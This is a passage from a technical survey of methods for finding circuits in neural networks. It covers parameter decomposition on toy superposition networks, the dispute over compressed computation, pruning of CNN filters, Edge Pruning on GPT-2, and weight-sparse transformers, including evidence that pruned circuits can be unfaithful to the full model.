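Here x is the list of five inputs, and W is a matrix with two rows and five columns. Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction, and the bias b and the ReLU remove small false readings.

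The expected answer is five parts, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 2 is on, for example, the other columns multiply inputs of zero in the first step. In the second step, the bias and the ReLU remove most of what those columns would add to the other outputs. Each part is therefore close to a single-feature circuit, from one input to the output with the same number. Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, cannot produce these five parts, because they give at most two for a matrix with two rows.

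Both methods found the five columns. The attribution-based method found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones (1 means the same direction), but its parts were about 11% too short. The stochastic method reached a similarity of 1.000, with lengths right to within 1% on average. Braun and colleagues found their attribution-based method very brittle on this network, probably because five features in two dimensions interfere so much. It worked better with 40 features in ten dimensions.

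*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* added a harder variant, with a 2 × 2 identity matrix between the two steps. An identity matrix returns its input unchanged, but it is easy to describe badly. For example, a transcoder could represent it as five separate rules, one for each feature, or as more rules if it had more latents. The stochastic method split it into only two subcomponents, both active on nearly every input. Neither subcomponent is meaningful by itself, and only their sum, the identity matrix, is a mechanism. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

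### Searching only for the parts that handle chosen inputs

Both methods split the whole network. In targeted parameter decomposition, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the parts that matter on the target data. The target data alone may not be enough for an ordinary decomposition to determine these parts. Christensen and Riggs (2025) took that simpler approach with individual prompts in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

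Suppose a weight matrix has a single row, W = (2, −1), and the second input is always zero in the target data. The part (2, 0) then gives the right output, but so does (2, 7). Using (2, 7) to predict or edit what the network does on data where the second input is nonzero would lead to large errors.

The targeted method deals with this by adding a second stream of data, drawn from the network's ordinary inputs, and a catch-all remainder. It replaces each weight matrix W with

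$$W'=\sum_{i=1}^{C} m_i\,U_iV_i^{\top}+m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_{i=1}^{C}U_iV_i^{\top}\Big)$$

The first sum contains C candidate subcomponents. Subcomponent i reads along the direction V_i and writes along U_i, and its mask m_i sets how much of it remains. The bracketed term is the remainder, Δ, the part of W that the subcomponents leave out. If every mask is 1, the two sums cancel and W′ equals W. The subcomponents alone do not have to add up to W, whereas in an ordinary decomposition they would.

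Each training step works as follows:

1. An auxiliary network predicts the causal importance μ_i of each subcomponent on each input. The mask m_i can take any value from μ_i to 1.
2. On a batch of target inputs, an optimiser searches for the masks that distort the network's output the most. It can set m_Δ anywhere from 0 to 1, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output even when the remainder is off. (Training also includes some random masks, which help in the early stages.)
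3. On a batch of ordinary inputs, the remainder stays fully on, and each m_i takes a random value in its allowed range. The output again has to stay the same.
4. A penalty on the importances applies to both batches, at double strength on the ordinary inputs. The remainder is exempt from it.

In the single-row example, the ordinary inputs steer training toward the part (2, 0), which has no effect on the second input, rather than (2, 7). On the ordinary input (0, 1), the correct output is −1. If the part is (2, 7), the remainder is (0, −8) and W′ gives 7m − 8, which is correct only when m = 1. The part therefore needs an importance of 1 on this input and incurs the penalty. If the part is (2, 0), the remainder is (0, −1) and the output is −1 for any m, so the importance can be 0.

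The method avoids explaining the rest of the network by moving anything that matters only on ordinary inputs into the remainder, which is not penalized.

### One target feature out of five

Vigouroux and Sharkey compare the naive and targeted versions on the five-feature network with the identity matrix, targeting only feature 2. This is close to deliberately searching for a single-feature circuit, except that the researcher chooses only the input, not the output.

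In the first matrix, the naive version gets the weights for feature 2 right but assigns arbitrary weights to the other four features. It also produces many subcomponents that are never active but still have nonzero weights for those four features. The targeted version finds exactly one subcomponent in each of the three matrices. The subcomponents in the first and last matrices resemble those from the full decomposition.

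The subcomponent in the identity matrix is different. It returns feature 2's direction unchanged but does not do the same for every other direction. If feature 2 had the direction (0.6, 0.8), one matrix that would do this is

```
0.36   0.48
0.48   0.64
```

This matrix maps (0.6, 0.8) to itself and maps the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) to zero, whereas the identity would leave both unchanged. The target data never have a component along the perpendicular direction, so the remainder can handle it. The method recovers the part of the identity matrix that feature 2 uses.

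A rank-1 matrix can output only one direction, so it cannot output two features that have different directions. If the target data includes a second feature, the method must therefore find a second subcomponent, and two directions are enough to determine every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix. With features 1, 2 and 3 as targets, Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered the complete identity matrix. Part of a larger mechanism can thus look specialised for one feature because the researcher targeted only that feature.

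The method requires the extracted parts to work without the remainder only on the target inputs, which in this experiment contain feature 2 alone. When feature 2 occurs with other features among the ordinary inputs, the remainder is fully on, so the parts for feature 2 never have to reproduce the network's output by themselves. In this network, they could not do so on those inputs.

To see why, suppose that the five directions have length 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle, in order, and that each output has a bias of −0.31. With every active feature at strength 1, the outputs are:

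| Active features | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

Outputs 1 and 5 are zero in all three cases. A trained network could bring 0.69 closer to 1 by using longer directions. When features 2 and 4 occur together, the network detects neither and instead activates the output for feature 3, whose direction lies between theirs. The circuit for feature 2 would still give 0.69 on output 2. The interaction between features 2 and 4 on that output is −0.69, which cancels the effect of feature 2.

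Features 4 and 5 have the same effect on feature 2. If the features are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs, feature 4 or 5 is also active on about 10% of the inputs where feature 2 is active. The extracted circuit can match the weights perfectly and still mispredict the network's behaviour on those inputs.

### A hundred features and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built a larger test network with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and usually zero. The network should turn each input x into x + ReLU(x), but its single hidden layer has only 50 neurons. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplies the x, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x). Each input enters along its own fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Any two directions overlap by only about 0.03 on average, so this network tests whether a method can separate computations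 that share neurons more than whether it can separate input directions.

The attribution-based method found a part for each of the 100 inputs. To check whether each part worked independently of the rest, Braun and colleagues switched on input 42 alone and repeatedly removed a random half of the parts. The output barely changed when the part for input 42 was kept, but the output for that input was badly wrong when its part was removed.

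When the test was repeated on ordinary inputs, removing parts that belonged to inactive inputs usually did little damage. It sometimes did a lot, because some parts also helped compute the output for a second input. A circuit containing only the part assigned to that second input would therefore have been incomplete.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits the same network more cleanly. The matrix leading into the neurons separates into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, whose connections to the neurons are almost the same as in the original network. The matrix leading out of the neurons separates into 50 subcomponents that tend to be active together, which the paper interprets as one block. The attribution-based method had split this second matrix into about 100 parts, a result that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes to a badly chosen number of active parts.

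The stochastic method has a similar but milder weakness. Several subcomponents respond to the same input if the penalty on importance is too weak, and the block of 50 breaks up into about one subcomponent per input if it is too strong, which resembles the answer the paper rejects. The bad settings do produce warning signs, such as importances well below 1 and large errors in the output, but a researcher who did not already expect a particular answer would have to rely on them.

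The method can also recover circuits that run through several layers. When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, it again found 100 subcomponents for the inputs, each using neurons from both layers. It also worked on a network with 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three layers. But the results in these deeper networks depended on the random start. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were also slightly too large, and the paper does not explain why.

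Vigouroux and Sharkey used the one-layer network to measure how much a search targeting inputs 5, 10 and 15 reduced computation. They recovered exactly three mechanisms in the first matrix, and these stayed inactive on the other inputs. They measured the drop in candidate parts and the fivefold drop in steps separately, so multiplying the two would not reliably estimate the total reduction.

The comparison also gives the targeted method favourable conditions, because the three inputs enter along nearly perpendicular directions and are easy to tell apart. The experiment does not show how the number of candidate parts or steps would grow if the target features overlapped heavily.

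### Can the method separate features that share a linear map?

One objection to the stochastic method is that it can produce only two kinds of result. It returns one part for each feature if the features entering a matrix are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, and it returns the whole matrix as a single block if there are more features than dimensions. The network with 50 neurons seems to support this objection. Its 100 inputs reach the first matrix along independent directions in 1,000 dimensions, and the method separates them. They reach the second matrix through a bottleneck of 50 neurons, and there the method returns one block. If the objection is right, the method separates features only where superposition is not a problem.

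How the method splits a matrix depends on what comes after it. The last matrix of the five-feature network receives five overlapping directions in two dimensions, and the full decomposition still finds five parts. It can do so because the ReLU that follows removes most of the false readings that the other parts would add. No such step comes directly after the identity matrix, so the method leaves it whole.

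It cannot do otherwise because the parts must add up to the identity. For five evenly spaced directions of length 1, the matrices that each keep only the component along one direction add up to 2.5 times the identity, so each would have to be multiplied by 0.4. Feature 2 would then get 0.4 of its value from its own matrix and 0.6 from the other four, so it would need all five. Two subcomponents that are always active are a shorter description than all five.

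A targeted search can return a full-strength slice for feature 2 because the remainder covers the difference between that slice and the full network. But separate searches for each of the five features would return slices that do not add up to the identity. These slices would be partly overlapping descriptions of one mechanism, so an explanation of the whole network built from them would count the same weights more than once.

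The right answer for the larger network's second matrix is harder to determine. Someone who expects 100 circuits might expect each to have its own readout. The argument for a single block is that 100 separate readouts from 50 neurons would be very noisy, so a network does better to apply one linear map to all the neurons at once. The stochastic paper says that its result also fits theoretical predictions better than the earlier split did.

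The objection does identify a limit of the toy evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* allows a matrix to have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns so that the method can capture computation on features in superposition, but none of these toy networks tests that ability. In the five-feature network, W has five parts, and its larger dimension is also five. In the larger network, the first matrix has 100 parts and 1,000 columns.

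### The dispute over what the fifty neurons compute

Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that their larger network might not truly perform computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons because few inputs are active at once. They called it "compressed computation" to avoid the claim. The evidence that something similar was happening was that the trained network had a lower loss than a naive solution, which dedicates each neuron to one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. The average of ReLU(x)² over the range from −1 to 1 is 1/6, and half the inputs are ignored, so the naive solution has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083, for each active input.

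Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found a different reason for this advantage (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, 2026; analysis first posted on a forum in June 2025). Because the 100 input directions overlap slightly, the residual connection passes on each input mixed with traces of the others. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting some of this mixing. The neurons' task is therefore equivalent to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M holds the corrections.

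Three experiments support this account. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network without M, it no longer beat the naive solution on inputs with few active features. When they used random matrices for M, the loss fell as the entries grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. The neurons also read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions where M can help most. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism, and a solution they built by hand from M alone did not match the trained network's loss.

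The recovered parts still match the weights that each input uses, so this does not make the decompositions wrong. But the part that reads input 42 presumably also corrects the traces of input 42 in other outputs, so calling it the circuit that computes ReLU for input 42 would leave out some of what it does. The savings that Vigouroux and Sharkey measured hold for this network, but they may not carry over to one that really computes in superposition.

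Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, built such a network by removing the residual connection and training it to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either get one feature exactly right and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28 respectively, so minimising squared error favours ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so minimising them favours spreading the error across both features.

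When trained to minimize squared errors, the network learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the errors, it learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without shared neurons. Shi and colleagues caution against generalizing from this result, because toy networks that only have to represent features learn to share dimensions even under squared error.

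In the new network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this mechanism by placing the activations that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. The network output the second feature in every pair they tried, so which feature it outputs depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact values.

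A circuit for one feature in this network would therefore consist of about six neurons, all of which also serve other features. The average weight from a feature to its own neurons is 0.34, so if features A and B share a neuron and A is 0.5, the neuron's activation is about 0.17. If B is then −0.5, it cancels A's contribution and the activation drops to zero. By itself, B = −0.5 would leave this neuron at zero, so the two features interact. A loses one of its five to seven neurons because of B, even though B's own correct output is zero. The circuit for A would be nearly right when A occurs alone, but would overestimate A's output when B is −0.5.

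Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the network, but did not do so in this paper. The network would be a more demanding test of a targeted search than the original one, because they have already worked out which neurons each feature uses and how the features share them.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* approaches the same problem by pairing each input with another chosen at random and measuring the difference between the network's two outputs. It then computes the gradient of this difference, which shows how a small change in each weight would make the first output more or less like the second. The method looks for a set of subnetworks, each a direction in the space of all weights, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient for any input. The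 subnetworks do not have to add up to the original weights.

The paper tests the method on four toy networks:

| Task | Subnetworks allowed | What the subnetworks handled |
|---|---|---|
| Restore 5 features from 2 dimensions | 5 | One feature each |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs, through 5 hidden neurons | 10 | One input each |
| Compute weighted sums of 30 inputs, in 6 groups that switch on together | 8 | One group each, with the spare ones unused |
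| Square each of 5 inputs, through 4 hidden layers | 5 | One input and its own square each |

In the second network, every input affects all ten outputs, so each subnetwork is a circuit from one input to many outputs. The training task fixed the correct strength of each effect in advance, and the strengths measured from the subnetworks matched them closely (r² = 0.92). The subnetworks reconstructed the gradients with an error of 6.4%, compared with 19% on the five-feature network. The paper attributes the 19% error to interference on inputs with several active features, and expects this error to be smaller in networks with more dimensions, where more directions can be nearly perpendicular.

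The third network tests mechanisms of higher rank. Because the five inputs in a group always switch on together, the expected result was one subnetwork of rank 5 for each group. The method found the groups, but subnetworks of rank 1 did nearly as well as those of rank 5, so a good fit does not reveal the true rank of a mechanism. The method also could not find a circuit for a single input from this data, since no input ever occurs without the rest of its group. Finding that circuit would require running the network on inputs that it never saw in training.

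The last network comes closest to having single-feature circuits that are not simple linear paths. Each of its five subnetworks uses four layers of ten neurons to compute the square of one input. The error was 32%, probably in large part because the settings allowed an average of only half a subnetwork for each input. Changing the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the intended output. Larger changes began to affect other outputs, though much less than the intended one.

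Changing several subnetworks at once also had mostly independent effects. This is encouraging, but it shows that changes to different weights interact little, not whether two input features interact when the weights are fixed. A gradient-based method could also miss a part of the network if removing it matters but changing it slightly does not. The paper acknowledges that such approximations may fail for some circuits.

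The paper suggests that a researcher could look for one circuit without splitting the whole network if they used pairs of inputs chosen to differ in a single behaviour instead of random pairs, but it does not test this.

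## Pruning experiments on trained networks

Pruning is a common way to look for circuits in networks trained on photographs, text or computer code, where there is no known circuit to check the result against. Researchers choose an output to preserve, decide which connections matter for it, delete the rest and measure how much of the output remains. Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller, and usually retrain the remaining weights afterwards. A circuit search has to keep those weights fixed, because retraining could create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one.

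### Preserving one feature of an image network

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, pruned convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. Each grid is a kernel, and it connects one map of activations to one map in the next layer. A filter adds up the outputs of its kernels to produce a new map. Hamblin and colleagues treated each filter's activations as a feature and each kernel as a possible edge of its circuit. They wanted the pruned weights that minimise

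$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\right|$$

Here f is the feature's activation on image x_i, θ is the original set of weights and θ̄ is the pruned set. Each entry of θ̄ must equal either the original weight or zero, and only a limited number may be nonzero. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864, so nobody can try them all. Hamblin and colleagues instead gave each kernel a score and kept the kernels with the highest scores. They compared three scores from earlier work on shrinking networks:

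- **ActGrad** multiplies a kernel's activations by the gradient of the feature. If an activation is 2 and the feature rises by 0.3 for each unit of it, removing the activation should lower the feature by about 0.6.
- **SNIP** does the same with the kernel's weights instead of its activations.
- **FORCE** computes SNIP scores in ten rounds and removes some kernels after each, so later scores come from a partly pruned network.

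The pruning methods were tested on 60 filters in each of several networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each filter, the experiments kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that could affect it, and measured the correlation between its original and pruned activations on 2,000 images.

The three scores did about equally well, and all of them beat a baseline that kept the kernels with the largest weights. A kernel with large weights may mainly serve other features, which can be seen from the gradient but not from the size of the weights. Rescoring in rounds brought no clear gain, even though removing one kernel can change how much another matters. Hamblin and colleagues note that each round approximates an approximation, so errors could build up.

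Some features could be reduced to much smaller circuits than others. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many near-zero kernels, all 896 features in the last three convolutional layers still had a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses when about half of the kernels were kept. However, 37% to 46% of the kernels in those layers were near zero before pruning, so removing them would have had little effect. With 20% or fewer of the kernels, some features survived almost intact while others degraded quickly. With 0.1%, about 81% of the circuits no longer contained any path from the image to the feature.

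One feature that did survive pruning is a filter in AlexNet's third layer, which depends on 12,864 kernels. A circuit of 13 kernels produced activations highly correlated with the original filter's. The diagram of these kernels suggests that the filter mainly responds to a magenta dot at the middle right of its field of view, although an image generated to excite the original filter looked far more complicated.

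Correlation is a lenient measure, however. A circuit whose activations are always half the original ones would have a correlation of 1, even though the next layer would receive the wrong values. Hamblin and colleagues also measured correlation on the same images they had used to score the kernels. The experiment fixes only the output feature, and the circuit has to handle whatever appears in 2,000 photographs, so it connects many input features to one output feature.

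### One filter, several circuits

Hamblin and colleagues came closer to isolating a single input feature by scoring kernels on selected images. They chose a filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds strongly both to image patches of terriers' faces and to patches of metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two kinds of patch might share a visual property that people overlook, in which case a single circuit should handle both, or the filter might combine two unrelated detectors.

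To find out, Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once using terrier patches and once using metal patches. As the circuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits shared their first-layer kernels, which detect simple patterns such as edges, but differed in later layers. As a control, they mixed the patches and split them randomly into two halves. The resulting circuits were nearly the same, and each preserved the responses to both categories. The difference between the terrier and metal circuits therefore reflects the network's computation and not just the use of two different samples.

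A filter that responds to concentric circles showed a similar split. The test images showed quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. A circuit pruned on one arc kept its response to arcs of other sizes but lost its response to other orientations. A second circuit, pruned on an arc at a different orientation, shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners lowered the filter's activation, and corners at different angles did so through largely separate sets of kernels.

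This is encouraging for extracting circuits between features, because well-chosen images can isolate one route into a filter. But the terrier circuit only describes how terriers activate the filter. On an arbitrary image, the activation may come from metal lines, so anyone tracing the circuit into the next layer has to account for both causes.

Pruning on one kind of image can also remove interactions. A search that uses only images of arcs can discard kernels whose only effect is to lower the activation on corners, so the resulting circuit might respond too strongly to an image with both arcs and corners. The terrier experiment used separate patches for each category, so it does not show whether the two responses simply add when a terrier and metal lines appear together.

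### Choosing edges together

Scoring connections one at a time can fail even on the inputs that the researcher cares about. Take a network with the output

```
output = x1 + 5·x2 − 5·x3
```

Suppose x1 is 0 or 1, x2 and x3 are always 1, and deleting an edge sets its term to 0. If the circuit may keep only one edge, gradient-based scores favour x2 or x3, because their terms are 5 and −5. A circuit with only x2 always outputs 5. Keeping x1 is best, because the other two terms cancel and the circuit then matches the network exactly. The score of x2 does not reflect this cancellation, because it does not depend on whether x3 is kept.

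In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once. They also argue that ACDC, a greedy search that tests edges one by one, misses how edges interact.

Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries its activation for the original prompt when its mask is 1, its activation for a slightly altered prompt when its mask is 0, and a mix of the two for values in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while moving most masks towards 0. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit.

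Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, with about 96.6% of the edges removed. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and how long each method took on one H100 GPU. A divergence of 0 means identical predictions, and random guessing between the two names would give 0.69.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
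|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Edge Pruning found the most faithful circuits at every sample size, and 200 examples gave most of the benefit. Unlike many earlier studies, this one measured faithfulness on examples not used in the search. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs. Its advantage over the other methods was smaller on two simpler tasks, perhaps because edges there can be judged fairly well one at a time.

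This is good evidence that choosing edges together finds better circuits for a task. But the edges again connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, so these circuits are much coarser than ones whose edges connect individual features.

### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed how the network was trained, rather than only how circuits were searched for. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one feature over many neurons.

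Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned an on-or-off mask for every node (a single neuron or a similarly small part). Nodes that were off were fixed at their average value over the training data. The search minimised a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

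Gao and colleagues found that, at any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They mainly measure size by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between nodes, which can be misleading because a sparse model has fewer edges to count. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer after training. The pruned model's circuits for image classes looked far simpler than the original's when measured by weights, but they were slightly larger when measured by nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. That model was not sparse from the start, so the result does not refute the 16-fold figure, but it shows that size comparisons can depend heavily on whether edges or nodes are counted.

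The circuit reaches the target loss with every other node fixed at its average activation, so it is sufficient for the task under that ablation. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped severely, so the rest of the model did not contain a full backup.

The circuit for closing strings is close to a single-feature circuit. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

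The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher looking for what else might directly affect these components therefore has at most 32 other connections to check. A dense model would have far more. According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage of sparse weights is that the interactions are certain to be sparse and to contain no interference weights.

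Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but in a text of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05. If this account is right, the model should treat long nested lists as flat.

Gao and colleagues checked the unpruned model and found that it made this mistake. An extra open bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error on a flat list. These failures are better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the circuit correctly predicted them on inputs unlike those used to find it. The effect of a bracket depends on the length of the text, so a circuit can contain an interaction and describe it correctly.

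These examples are favourable, though, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. They studied each by hand for about a day. The short description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 other channels and neurons. They also rescaled two of the remaining activations to make up for removing parts they judged redundant.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. To apply the approach to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, together with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. They suggest saving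 computation by training the sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, but they did not try this.

### Circuits that do the task differently from the network

A small circuit with a low task loss can do the task, but the full network may do it in another way. The forum study *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests for this in two-layer models trained on simple stories. It uses three tasks:

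- choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

This study set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. It counted nodes instead of edges, and the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on the two pronoun tasks, so counting edges probably does not explain all of the original 16-fold difference. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was more modest.

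The author then replaced the "he" or "she" task with a meaningless one, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Pruning had made parts of the trained model perform a task that the model had never learned. Earlier studies had likewise found that a suitable mask can make a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

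A search that compares the circuit with the full model's own output, as Edge Pruning does, would not reward a circuit for learning the meaningless task. But this comparison would not catch every problem. In one circuit for the real pronoun task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all words, while the same head in the original model attended strongly to the name. The circuit left out this step, which the model uses to find the name, but still answered correctly because the values the head copied were large only on names, so the other words added almost nothing.

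Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. In the pruned model, one node's activation was positive if the first name was female and negative if it was male, and the node helped to choose the pronoun. In the original model, its activation on the last word did not depend on the first name. Interpretations of such nodes in the pruned model therefore do not apply to the original model.

The most direct evidence of unfaithfulness comes from the task with two names. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so matching the pronoun to the first name gave the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 searches from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits they found followed the second rule, which is wrong, and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model was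 right on 81% of these same-gender prompts and 89% of opposite-gender prompts.

The author concludes that the model must have been using the right rule. The drop from 89% to 81% would also fit a model that mostly uses the right rule but has a weak tendency towards the wrong one. In that case, pruning would have kept a minor mechanism and discarded the main one. Either way, the circuit would predict the wrong answer on prompts that the model usually gets right.

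### How deletion can produce the right answer

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, while the rest of the model adds 10 in a perpendicular direction. After rescaling to length 1, the component towards the right answer is about 0.2. A circuit that keeps one of the 20 nodes and removes everything else has a component of 0.1 before rescaling and 1 afterwards, which makes it far more confident in the right answer than the full model.

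The forum study prevented this by fixing the rescaling factors at their values in the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In one sparse model, they generalised better to two names of the same gender, but in a smaller one they generalised worse, so normalisation cannot be the only problem.

Cancellation is another possible cause. Someone who works on parameter decomposition replied to the post and reported similar trouble when pruning graphs of a language model's computations. If a search can delete many important nodes, it can pick a set whose effects cancel to give the right answer. Choosing edges together takes interactions into account, but it also allows this kind of cancellation. For example, in the network with the output x1 + 5·x2 − 5·x3, learned masks correctly find that deleting both x2 and x3 does no harm while the two are equal, but the resulting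 circuit is wrong by 5 whenever one is on and the other is off.

The reply proposes searching for the combination of left-out nodes whose removal does the most damage, a remedy that parameter decomposition already uses in training. In the example, deleting x3 and leaving x2 in place changes the output by 5, which shows that the circuit is missing something. This second search needs limits, such as a single choice for a whole batch of inputs, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

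Another commenter, apparently from the team that trained the original sparse models, praises the evidence that nodes change their roles but is surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". This difference limits what the critique shows about the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. The critic agrees that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name, and blames the pruning method, not sparse training.

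Gao and colleagues' test of necessity does not establish that their circuits work the way the full model does, because a node can be necessary for a task and still play a different role there. Their successful predictions about long lists are stronger evidence, but they cover only one circuit. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, under which any deleted node could take any value it has on ordinary text. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly warn that a circuit found by their method can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

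### Examples, computation and lost behaviour

Pruning for a narrow purpose can require very few examples. Hamblin and colleagues used 2,000 images to find a circuit for a filter in general, but only one image to find a circuit for an arc. They ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card. Edge Pruning needed 200 examples and less than an hour on GPT-2 small.

The savings in computation are less reliable. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues used 3,840 training examples and 32 H100 GPUs. Gao and colleagues used batches of only 64 pairs of prompts, but their search was so sensitive to its settings that they ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. A search also has to start with masks covering the whole model, however small the final circuit is.

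Pruning with few or very similar examples makes it easier to lose behaviour without noticing. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. If a search replaces a node's value with its value on the other prompt, the name stays the same, so the search misses the part of the model that copies it. Replacing the node's value with its average over general training data removes the name, so a circuit has to include that part to do the task. Gao and colleagues found that swapping values within pairs made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits.

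Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, note that the dominant methods for finding circuits focus on one behaviour and its associated inputs, which leaves out what a component does on other inputs.

The hidden loss can be large, as in the CodeLlama experiment, where the task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With a plain instruction as the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.9 million was right 79.25% of the time, close to the full model's 82%. But it gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the prompts, so some of its errors differed from the model's. When Bhaskar and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt instead, the full model's accuracy rose to 89.25% and the circuit's fell to 74.5%. The gap in accuracy grew from 2.75 percentage points to 14.75, although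 the expressions were of the same kind.

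## Tracing links between learned features in language models

Edge Pruning connects whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which carries many features. To trace links between individual features in a language model, researchers first need a list of features, called a dictionary. They usually get one by training sparse autoencoders or transcoders on the model's activations. Each entry is a learned feature, which may or may not match a feature the model uses. Researchers can then draw the model's computation as a graph, where the nodes are learned features and each edge is a number that measures how much one feature affects another.

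### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. They covered the outputs of every attention and MLP layer, as well as the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

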